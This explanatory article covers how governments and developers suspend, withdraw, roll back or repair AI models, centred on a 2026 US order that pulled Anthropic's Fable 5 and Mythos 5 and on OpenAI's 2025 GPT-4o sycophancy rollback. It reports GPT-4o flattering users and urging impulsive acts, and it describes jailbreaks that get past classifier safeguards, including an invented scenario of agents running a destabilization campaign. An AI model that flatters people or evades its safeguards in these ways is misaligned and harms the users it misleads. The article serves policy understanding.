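# Revoking and suspending AI licenses and recalling deployed AI models

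## What an AI license is and what taking it back can mean

A license is official permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. An AI license would permit its holder to develop, run or distribute a given model. A former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of the airwaves, traces licensing in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) to a 1217 revision of Magna Carta and to an English act of 1552, which required licenses for alehouses to control the "abuses and disorders" inside them.

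Much of the control that licensing provides comes from the threat of losing the license. A pub owner who loses a license has to close, but an AI developer still has the model, and thousands of other people may have it too. "Taking back an AI license" can therefore mean half a dozen things, with very different results.

### How a model runs and who holds it

A large AI model is mostly a file of numbers called weights. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) explains that a developer fills the model with random values on a cluster of thousands of specialized chips, then trains it on massive amounts of data, which adjusts those values until the program can write software or pass the bar exam. Running the finished model is called inference. A computer uses the weights to do a great deal of arithmetic on a user's text and produces an answer. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing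 power can do this, even without permission.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Users send requests over a network and get answers back, never the file. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the file and anyone may download it, as Meta did with its Llama models. (Many people say "open source" for this, which is loose, since the term normally refers to program code.)

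Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that fits a finished model to a particular task. It costs very little compared with the original training. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, put the original cost at around a hundred million dollars in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 (transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). As an example of cheap fine-tuning, he described someone retraining a public model to act as an internet troll.

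The most important distinction for revocation is whether the developer still controls the model. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said at the same hearing that a developer with control can monitor how people use the model, cut off a user, or change what the model will do, but can do none of this after an uncontrolled release.

### What a license would permit

A government might license at least four activities: training a model, using it inside the company, offering it to the public, and distributing its weights. Published schemes divide the process differently. Smith separates hardware, training and deployment, and imagines Microsoft holding a license for its data centers while OpenAI holds one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* distinguishes making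 the hardware, creating the models and disseminating them. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones at any given time.) Neither scheme lists internal use separately, which looks like a gap because a company can benefit a lot from a model it never sells, for instance by having it write the code for the next one.

If the permissions are separate, a regulator can withdraw one without affecting the others. A company might lose the right to offer a model to the public but keep using it in-house. It might lose the right to post weights but keep its hosted service, or lose the right to train a successor but keep offering the current model to customers. Smith also describes a single license that the developer must obtain before development begins and whose conditions cover both training and deployment. Losing that license could stop all of these activities at once. Another license he describes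 is needed only for deployment but includes conditions on how the developer trained the model. Under that scheme, a regulator could punish careless training by blocking the release, but the developer could still lawfully keep the finished weights on its servers.

The effect of revoking a license also depends on what the license covers. Bengio spoke of licenses for people and organizations, and revoking one of those could stop every model the organization runs. Revoking a license for a single model would leave its maker free to offer another. In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning (2026) proposes a narrower license, a digital certificate for one system, in one jurisdiction, for one use. A regulator could then revoke a model's permission to work in hospitals without affecting its permission to route freight. Each system would get five scores, for risk, alignment with human goals, effects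 on third parties, human control and auditability, and would have to reach the threshold on all five. (The formula needs correcting, because Saparning defines the risk score as expected harm, which would make it easier for a more dangerous system to pass.) The proposal is one engineer's sketch, and no government has adopted it.

### Six measures and three questions

People who debate AI licenses use the terms for taking them back loosely, and "recall" most loosely. The definitions below are close to those in ordinary product regulation.

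A suspension is a temporary order to stop an activity. It lasts until it expires, the authority withdraws it, or a final decision replaces it. Revocation removes the license permanently, and a holder who wants it back must apply again. Both measures affect the holder's permission, but neither by itself changes the model's weights.

The other four act on the product. Withdrawal stops further supply but does not affect copies already supplied. A recall is an effort to retrieve, disable or correct those copies. A rollback replaces a deployed model with an earlier version. Deletion destroys the trained model or the data the developer used to make it, and a deletion order is a legal order to do so.

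| Measure | Is it reversible? | Does it reach copies already supplied? | Whose cooperation does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Yes, by design | No | The license holder's, and that of any cloud firm running the model |
| Revocation | Only through a new application | No | The same as for suspension |
| Withdrawal | Yes, supply can resume | No | The maker's and its distributors' |
| Recall | Usually, if the holder keeps a disabled copy or the maker can reissue it | Yes, where someone can find them | Every holder's, unless the maker can disable copies remotely |
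| Rollback | Yes, while the newer version still exists | Only copies that the maker can update | The maker's and its cloud partners' |
| Deletion | No, short of retraining or finding a surviving copy | Only copies whose holders the order binds | Each holder's, plus somebody to check |

An imaginary model with every kind of user can illustrate how these differ. Its maker runs it as a chat service. Two cloud firms run copies in their own data centers and sell access to them. Several hundred business customers have fine-tuned the model, mostly on the maker's or the cloud firms' machines. The maker has also posted the weights, and tens of thousands of strangers have downloaded them.

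Suppose a regulator suspends the permission to offer the model to the public. The maker can switch off its chat service the same day. The cloud firms have the weights and could keep running the model, so whether they also stop depends on the wording of the order or, if it doesn't cover them, on their contracts with the maker. If they stop, customers' fine-tuned versions on their machines go down too, even the harmless ones, since each is the same model with some adjustments. Strangers with their own copies of the weights are unaffected. Revocation would have the same effect on the first day, but customers who might have waited out a suspension would then have to rebuild on something else.

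Withdrawing this model ends all use of the hosted version, because the provider has to supply each answer and users never had a copy. This makes hosted AI unusually easy to stop compared with drugs or cars. For the open-weight version, the maker takes down the download page, but every copy already downloaded keeps working.

For a rollback, the maker and the cloud firms load last year's version, if they kept it and it doesn't have the fault. Customers would have to redo their fine-tuning on the older model, because their adjustments were made for the newer model's weights. Strangers who have copies of the newer model would still have them after the rollback.

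To recall a model, its maker has to reach the people who have it. The maker has addresses for the cloud firms and its paying customers, and can ask them to disable or replace their copies, but it probably has none for strangers who have copies. Even people who are contacted may not act. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut senator who chaired the July 2023 hearing and had handled consumer cases as a state attorney general, complained that many consumers did nothing when a product was recalled.

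Deletion is the most drastic of the six and could be the worst choice for this model. Once the maker and the cloud firms erase their copies, only the people who downloaded the weights still have the model. Nobody monitors them, and the maker can no longer run the model to work out how they might misuse it. If nobody had downloaded the weights, the same order could have eliminated every copy.

### Where the proposal came from

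Licensing became a prominent proposal in Congress on May 16, 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee (*Senate Hearing 118-037*). Senator Lindsey Graham noted that nuclear power plants need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and asked whether AI tools needed the same treatment. Altman said yes. When later asked for specific reforms, he first proposed a new agency that licenses work above some level of capability and "can take that license away". He had future systems in mind more than the chatbots of 2023. He thought the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power used to make a model, but he preferred one based on dangerous abilities, such as helping to create novel biological agents.

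Of the other two witnesses, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's, and a monitoring agency afterwards "with authority to call things back". Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She conceded that some tools might need a license but wanted the law to regulate particular uses of AI, mostly through existing regulators.

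In May, Graham had described revocation as a company being "taken out of business". At the July hearing, discussion shifted from the company to its product. Blumenthal listed a licensing regime for high-risk development among the rules he hoped to write. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called for involuntary recall of any system that broke set rules, with violations ranging from defaming real people to helping terrorists build biological weapons. He argued that no agency could match the money going into AI, which he put at roughly $10 billion a month. But a company might go bankrupt if its system stayed recalled until it could prove the fault would never recur, and he expected that risk to make companies spend their own money on understanding their systems.

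The incentive is real, but the standard is very severe. Russell told the senators that the inner workings of large language models remain a mystery, and a developer that can't explain its model can hardly prove that it will never defame anyone again. In practice, his recall would have been closer to a permanent ban on such models. It was also mainly a withdrawal in the sense used above, since he spoke of removing systems from the market, not of tracking down copies. Amodei asked for less. He said that tests are immature, so at some point a model will pass them and then turn out to be unsafe, and there must be a way of recalling it "or modifying things". That is a good argument for having some power over models after release, even for people who dislike licensing altogether.

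Many people disliked the licensing scheme. The former FCC chairman writing for Brookings had overseen more than three million licenses to use the airwaves, and in his experience they ended up protecting the businesses that held them. He expected AI licenses to do the same for the largest developers. He also thought the scheme was impractical, because anyone refused a license could adapt a free open-weight model. He compared this to pirate radio, including a station in a Brooklyn attic that used a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter until the FCC shut it down.

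The competition argument applies only partly to AI. Airwaves are scarce, so a license for one broadcaster shuts out another, whereas a regulator could license every AI developer that met the standard. The cost of meeting it would still favor big firms, and Smith, who is sympathetic to licensing, accepts that excessive burdens could entrench a few of them. The pirate comparison, if anything, understates how hard enforcement would be, because FCC vans find a pirate station by its signal, and a person running a downloaded model at home doesn't broadcast one.

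Altman himself became less enthusiastic. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 testimony.

The United States still has no general license for frontier models. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (November 5, 2026) describes several competing proposals still before it. California, New York and Illinois have frontier-model laws, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, not on permission. No other jurisdiction appears to have a general license either, though the evidence there is thinner. The European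 Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers but, Saparning complains, never declares that a particular system may operate. China comes closer because it requires providers of many public-facing generative AI services to register with the authorities before launch, but that requirement applies to the service, not to training or possessing a frontier model.

A government can stop even a model it never licensed. In June 2026, US export-control restrictions led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models for nearly three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

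## Suspending access to a model the developer hosts

A developer suspends a hosted model mainly by refusing to answer requests. The developer's servers check who sent each request before passing any text to the model. Someone using a chat app has logged in to an account. Other programs reach the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets one program use another, and their requests include an API key, a long secret code that the developer issues to each customer. If the problem is with particular customers, the developer can cancel their accounts and keys. To suspend one model for everybody, it is easier to leave the keys working and remove that model from the list they unlock. Customers can then keep using the developer's other models.

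The developer can let requests already in progress finish or cut them off, and then stop inference by unloading the weights from the chips. The weights stay in storage, so the developer can restore the model by reloading them.

Cloud firms that resell the model need separate instructions, because they have their own customers and keys. When Anthropic restored a suspended model on July 1, 2026, it started with its own services and promised to restore access on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

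Agents are harder to stop cleanly. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to decide its next step, such as editing a file or sending an email. Without the model it can't choose another step, but tasks it has already started, such as a file transfer on a customer's server, may continue because they don't depend on the model. An agent that loses its model halfway through reorganizing a database can leave the data inconsistent. With enough warning, a developer can refuse new jobs and let running ones reach a safe stopping point. If the agents themselves are the danger, the developer has to cut them off immediately, and customers have to cancel the passwords and permissions they gave the agents.

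Whoever suspends access must also decide whether the developer's own staff may keep using the model. Engineers usually need to run it to reproduce the fault and test a repair. But internal use is itself a risk if the concern is that an insider will misuse the model or that it will do damage inside the company's own network. An order to stop selling the model doesn't address internal use, and an order about who may have access to the model can unintentionally allow or forbid it.

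### Limits short of a shutdown

Most problems don't require shutting a model down. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) adapt the way computer-security teams respond to break-ins into a plan for AI developers. They call any restriction on a released model a deployment correction and sort these corrections into five kinds.

| Kind of correction | What the developer can do | Main weakness |
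|---|---|---|
| Limits by user | Block certain people or groups, or admit only an approved list | The developer has to know who its users are |
| Limits by frequency | Cap the number of prompts, calls to other software, users, or applications built on the model | One dangerous answer can still get through |
| Limits by capability | Filter answers, shorten the text the model can handle at once, stop customers fine-tuning it, restrict what it does on its own, or try to train a dangerous skill out of it | Filters miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones |
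| Limits by use | Ban high-stakes applications, offer only narrow versions, or cut off web browsing and other tools | The developer has to know what its customers are doing |
| Full shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut power to its machines, destroy it, or keep it off until independent reviewers approve its return | Harmless users lose the model too |

Developers can combine these measures. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on customers' prompts, which makes agents built on its model far more useful. Journalists then discover that some of those agents are running a campaign to destabilize a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has already approved as safety-critical, such as emergency services. In the other scenario, attackers use a leaked rival model to write prompts that defeat a company's filters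 faster than the company can repair them. The company's model gives out, among other things, a method for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the service running for approved customers, but decides that the attackers could hack into those accounts and shuts the model down for everybody.

O'Brien and colleagues want developers to decide in advance which events trigger which corrections, who can order them, and what customers will fall back on (an older model, ordinary software or human operators). They also suggest that developers write their right to make corrections into their contracts. Some triggers should be automatic, because by the time a manager reads an alert about a pathogen design, the user already has the design. As an example of shared authority, they cite Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

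O'Brien and colleagues consider these restrictions largely unenforceable for open-weight models. Even with a hosted model, a developer can limit access by user only to the extent that it knows who its users are. Because of this problem, a restriction on foreigners in June 2026 led to a shutdown for everyone.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both are versions of the same model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards that included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that look like hacking.

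Officials were already uneasy about who had access. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved 111 organizations for Mythos, an earlier version of which came out in April. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

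A warning from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, triggered the suspension. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 and then told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

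On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily. An Anthropic source told Axios that on a 1 p.m. call the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. The formal letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access.

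Lutnick's central demand was that Anthropic, until further notice, get a Commerce Department license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no basis for the restriction.

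Read literally, this applied only to foreign users, so Americans could have kept both models. But Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were American, because an email address and a payment card don't show nationality. Even a passport check would have wrongly blocked lawful permanent residents, whom the export rules don't treat as foreign. Anthropic therefore turned both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

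Officials seem to have wanted the shutdown. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realizing that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

Anthropic called the episode a recall, though in product-safety terms it was a withdrawal. Commerce created a new requirement for a license that Anthropic didn't have. There was no existing license to suspend, but the practical result was a suspension with no end date.

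Anthropic needed less than five hours from the letter, or about nine from the first ultimatum, to remove a product that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. This shows that a government can stop a hosted model quickly, at least when the developer is within its jurisdiction and complies. The case is much weaker evidence about established models, because Fable 5 had been out for three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica after three days, also before many other products depended on these chatbots. Fable's users could go back to whatever they had used before its release. The organizations using Mythos probably lost more, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities suffered. Nobody has yet tried to switch off a model that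 hospitals or banks have relied on for years.

### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the government's case in a post on June 13. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the fault or take the model down, Amodei refused, and they "reluctantly" issued the control. Sacks denied that the jailbreak was minor. He argued that it was serious if it let people operate a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as one.

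Anonymous officials gave other reasons. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one said that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Others complained that the company had failed to honor a recent executive order on AI and cybersecurity. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the company's first response to the Amazon finding was that "this is not a real issue".

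Chinese access to Mythos was another concern. The White House said it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to the model. Semafor, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to the model and might copy its abilities. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials hadn't raised Chinese access in the conversations about the Fable jailbreak.

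In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, denied to a House committee that a phone call had decided the matter. He said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026), and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for assessing models.

Anthropic was an interested party, as it had filed to list its shares and wanted its product back on sale. In a statement on June 12, the company wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said that the flaws it had seen found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. It also said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards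 before launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet block every jailbreak, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop new releases across the industry. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem.

By June 30 Anthropic had compared Fable with other models. It reported that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also disclosed that Fable had in one case written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, a fact its first statement had left out. Every model Anthropic tested could also write such code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

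Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought the response was far out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Anthropic gave her the report, so her opinion isn't entirely independent of the company, but other cybersecurity experts also told the administration in an open letter that leading rival models had the same weakness.

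Anthropic and the officials were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic tested what Amazon's researchers had got out of the model, while officials worried about what someone else might get out of it with the same jailbreak. One official told Axios that rival models were less capable than Mythos and so didn't pose the same threat. That argument holds if the jailbreak gave access to Mythos-level hacking, which Anthropic denies. A US official said the government had run its own tests, but Axios didn't report any results from them.

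The later reviews don't settle the matter either. The same US official said CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which suggests that government specialists saw something worth fixing. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. A shutdown and relaunch would look much the same from outside whether the engineers had removed a real danger or convinced a customer that there had never been much danger.

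### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks were deadlocked, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, and many AI security experts say there is no known way to build them.

Lutnick first relaxed the order on June 26, writing that the talks had produced "significant progress" and allowing Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The order had therefore barred Anthropic's foreign staff for two weeks from the model their company was trying to repair. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, had warned at the start that controls on foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

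Fable 5 remained unavailable until Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. In a statement reproduced in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), he cited his export-control bureau's new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented". By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported jailbreak, and it restored access on July 1.

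In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, the government began with a full shutdown, then allowed access only to approved users, and ended by limiting the model's capabilities. A developer following their plan would more often try the narrower measures first. Officials might reply that they had first asked for a repair and Anthropic refused. That reply is hard to judge without knowing exactly what they asked for on June 12 and whether anyone could have built it in 90 minutes.

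### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. With such a letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that Kessler runs, can privately tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor sales to China, usually for specific customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). It had never used one on this scale.

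Lutnick cited two legal authorities, which the law firm Mayer Brown analyzes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users, or be used for military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries such as China and Russia.

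The second authority covers military intelligence in a few countries, so it doesn't obviously justify withholding a chatbot from civilians elsewhere. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a military-intelligence risk, but it knew of no precedent for using that risk to require a license for every foreign person.

It is also unclear whether using a hosted model exports anything. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might claim to control: the weights, some of the model's answers, and access to the running model. The weights fit the rule best, since they are the technology itself, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect employees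 and not customers. Some answers might also fit, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and a model could write out such information. The claim to control access to the running model is the broadest of the three and the hardest to defend.

BIS had taken a different view in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, saying that using cloud software remotely wasn't an export unless technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

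Commerce's best counterargument may rest on distillation, the practice of sending a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on its answers. If enough access lets a foreign company copy a model's abilities, access begins to look like a transfer of the technology, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes use it to reconstruct the source code that programmers wrote. By the same logic, a model's answers shouldn't count as a release merely because someone might train a copy on them. The comparison seems right as a reading of the rules, although distillation remains a worry.

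Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he was writing on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to infer which authorities Lutnick had used. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

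Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, he said, but BIS doesn't need their formal approval to issue an "is informed" letter. That may be a complete answer for section 744.22. Four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick about the other authority in a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They wrote that section 4817(b)(2) requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology for control. Kessler's reported testimony doesn't explain why that process didn't apply.

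### Licensing without published standards

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary pre-release testing. The order stated that the relevant section did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the administration created a licensing system anyway, without a statute or public rules. Its evidence includes OpenAI's June 26 release of GPT-5.6, which the company limited to a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

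Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, reaches much the same conclusion from the opposite side of politics. He dislikes the Food and Drug Administration's approval process and would not want it for AI, but he points out that the agency has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, whereas no outsider knows what made Fable 5 too dangerous or what made it safe again. The free-market R Street Institute worries that, because all software has flaws that need patching, a government that can shut down a model over one flaw could do it to any model at any time.

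Several critics still want the government to have some such power. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that companies shouldn't decide alone what risks society bears, but calls the June order the worst version of licensing because it came after release and rested on no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026) argues that the government can't be passive as these abilities emerge, but that the action raised serious concerns about process and transparency.

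Amodei holds a version of this view too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that two days before the order, he had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. In an essay that month, he also wanted the government to be able to block models that such testing showed to be unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. His company has an obvious reason to prefer rules to orders by telephone, but it had asked for rules before it became the target.

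A published standard would need to specify how severe a jailbreak must be before the government acts. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how much it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. The company is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. On Anthropic's own evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first test, since weaker models could do the same things. The scheme usefully measures the difference a jailbreak makes, which is what the two sides disagreed about in June. A government would still want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

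According to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026), Kessler told Congress that the June restrictions were a step toward objective, government-wide standards. He also told the committee companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary path. In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework for testing new models before release and declined to publish it.

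## Rolling back or repairing a model instead of withdrawing it

Most users lose much less from a rollback than from a suspension, because the service carries on with an earlier version of the model. A regulator might therefore prefer to order a rollback, but often one isn't possible.

### What a rollback requires

Storing the old weights costs little, but running the old model again also requires the software that served it, the instructions and filters tuned for it, and enough chips, which by then are running the newer version. If the old model has been in storage for two years, engineers may first have to adapt it to new hardware. An agency that wanted to be able to order rollbacks would have to make developers keep the previous version ready to run, which costs money and leaves one more set of weights that someone could steal.

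A rollback fixes only faults that the newer version introduced, and the earlier version must also be acceptable. Going back from Fable 5 to an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8 wouldn't have stopped the behavior in Amazon's report, since the older models that Anthropic tested could do the same. It would have removed Fable's stronger hacking skills, which seem to have worried officials more. Officials would have had to decide which problem they wanted to fix before judging whether Opus 4.8 was a safe replacement. An older model can also have faults that the developer repaired only in the newer one, and the first model of its kind has no predecessor.

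A rollback can also break software that customers have built on the newer model. Suppose an insurer's program sends each claim file to the model in one piece. The older version may not accept a file that long, which would stop the program. Or it may accept the file but misread more of the claims, which is worse because nobody notices for a while. An order that takes effect within an hour leaves the insurer no time to test the older version. A rollback does the least damage in the first few days after an update, before customers have built much on the new version.

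### Which repair cures which fault

If no earlier version is suitable, the developer can try to repair the current one. The quickest repair is to change the system prompt, the written instructions that the developer places before every conversation and users normally don't see. A new system prompt can tell the model to flatter people less or to stop giving medication doses. This works well for tone and habits but badly against determined users, because the model still has all its abilities and a clever user may persuade it to ignore its instructions.

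A filter, such as Fable's classifiers, is better against determined users because it is separate from the model and can block an answer whatever the model does. But it only works on faults it can recognize, such as code for breaking into a server. Flattery is harder to filter because a single answer praising a user's business plan may be reasonable, and the harm comes from thousands of answers that are each a little too agreeable.

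Some of a model's abilities depend on separate software, which the developer can disconnect. A model with no connection to an email program can't send email, whatever the prompt. This is probably the most reliable repair, but it doesn't remove skills contained in the weights, such as persuasion or knowledge of chemistry, and it takes the tool away from everyone who used it properly.

The lasting fix for a fault in a model's weights is to replace them, either with an earlier version or with a newly trained one. New training is slow and can introduce new faults. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI had to roll back an update that had passed its tests.

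### The GPT-4o reversal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this behavior could be unsafe for people who were emotionally dependent on the chatbot or had mental health problems.

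Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

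Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Sam Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version again and that paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder,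 2025).

Some users had the faulty model for as long as five days, including the day the rollback took. Conditions were about as favorable as they could be, because the previous version had been in service the week before, few people could have built anything on the new one, and OpenAI wanted the change as much as its critics did. An agency ordering a rollback of a year-old model used by banks shouldn't expect to complete it in a day.

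### The Fable 5 repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier as a filter for Fable 5 and did not mention any change to the model's weights in its announcement. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but too little to help an attacker.

The figure is Anthropic's own and covers one technique. It is also less reassuring than it seems if someone keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of succeeding, a person who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and a developer can close the account of someone who makes that many. A regulator would still want to know how many attempts Anthropic tested and how much they varied.

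The new classifier blocks more innocent requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still hasn't reached anything dangerous. The company calls this a safety margin, and it had already made Fable's margin much wider than any earlier model's. Anthropic promises to refine the new classifier but gives no figure for the extra false alarms, so outsiders can't judge whether the added protection justifies them.

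When the classifier blocks a request, Fable notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. This is in effect a rollback for a single request, and it inconveniences the user far less than a flat refusal. But Opus 4.8 is one of the weaker models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so the filter might block someone repeating Amazon's experiment, only for Opus 4.8 to give them much the same answer. The fallback makes sense if the purpose is to keep people away from abilities that only the newer model has, but if the government objected to the answers themselves, the repair may have changed little.

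### Recalling cars by software update

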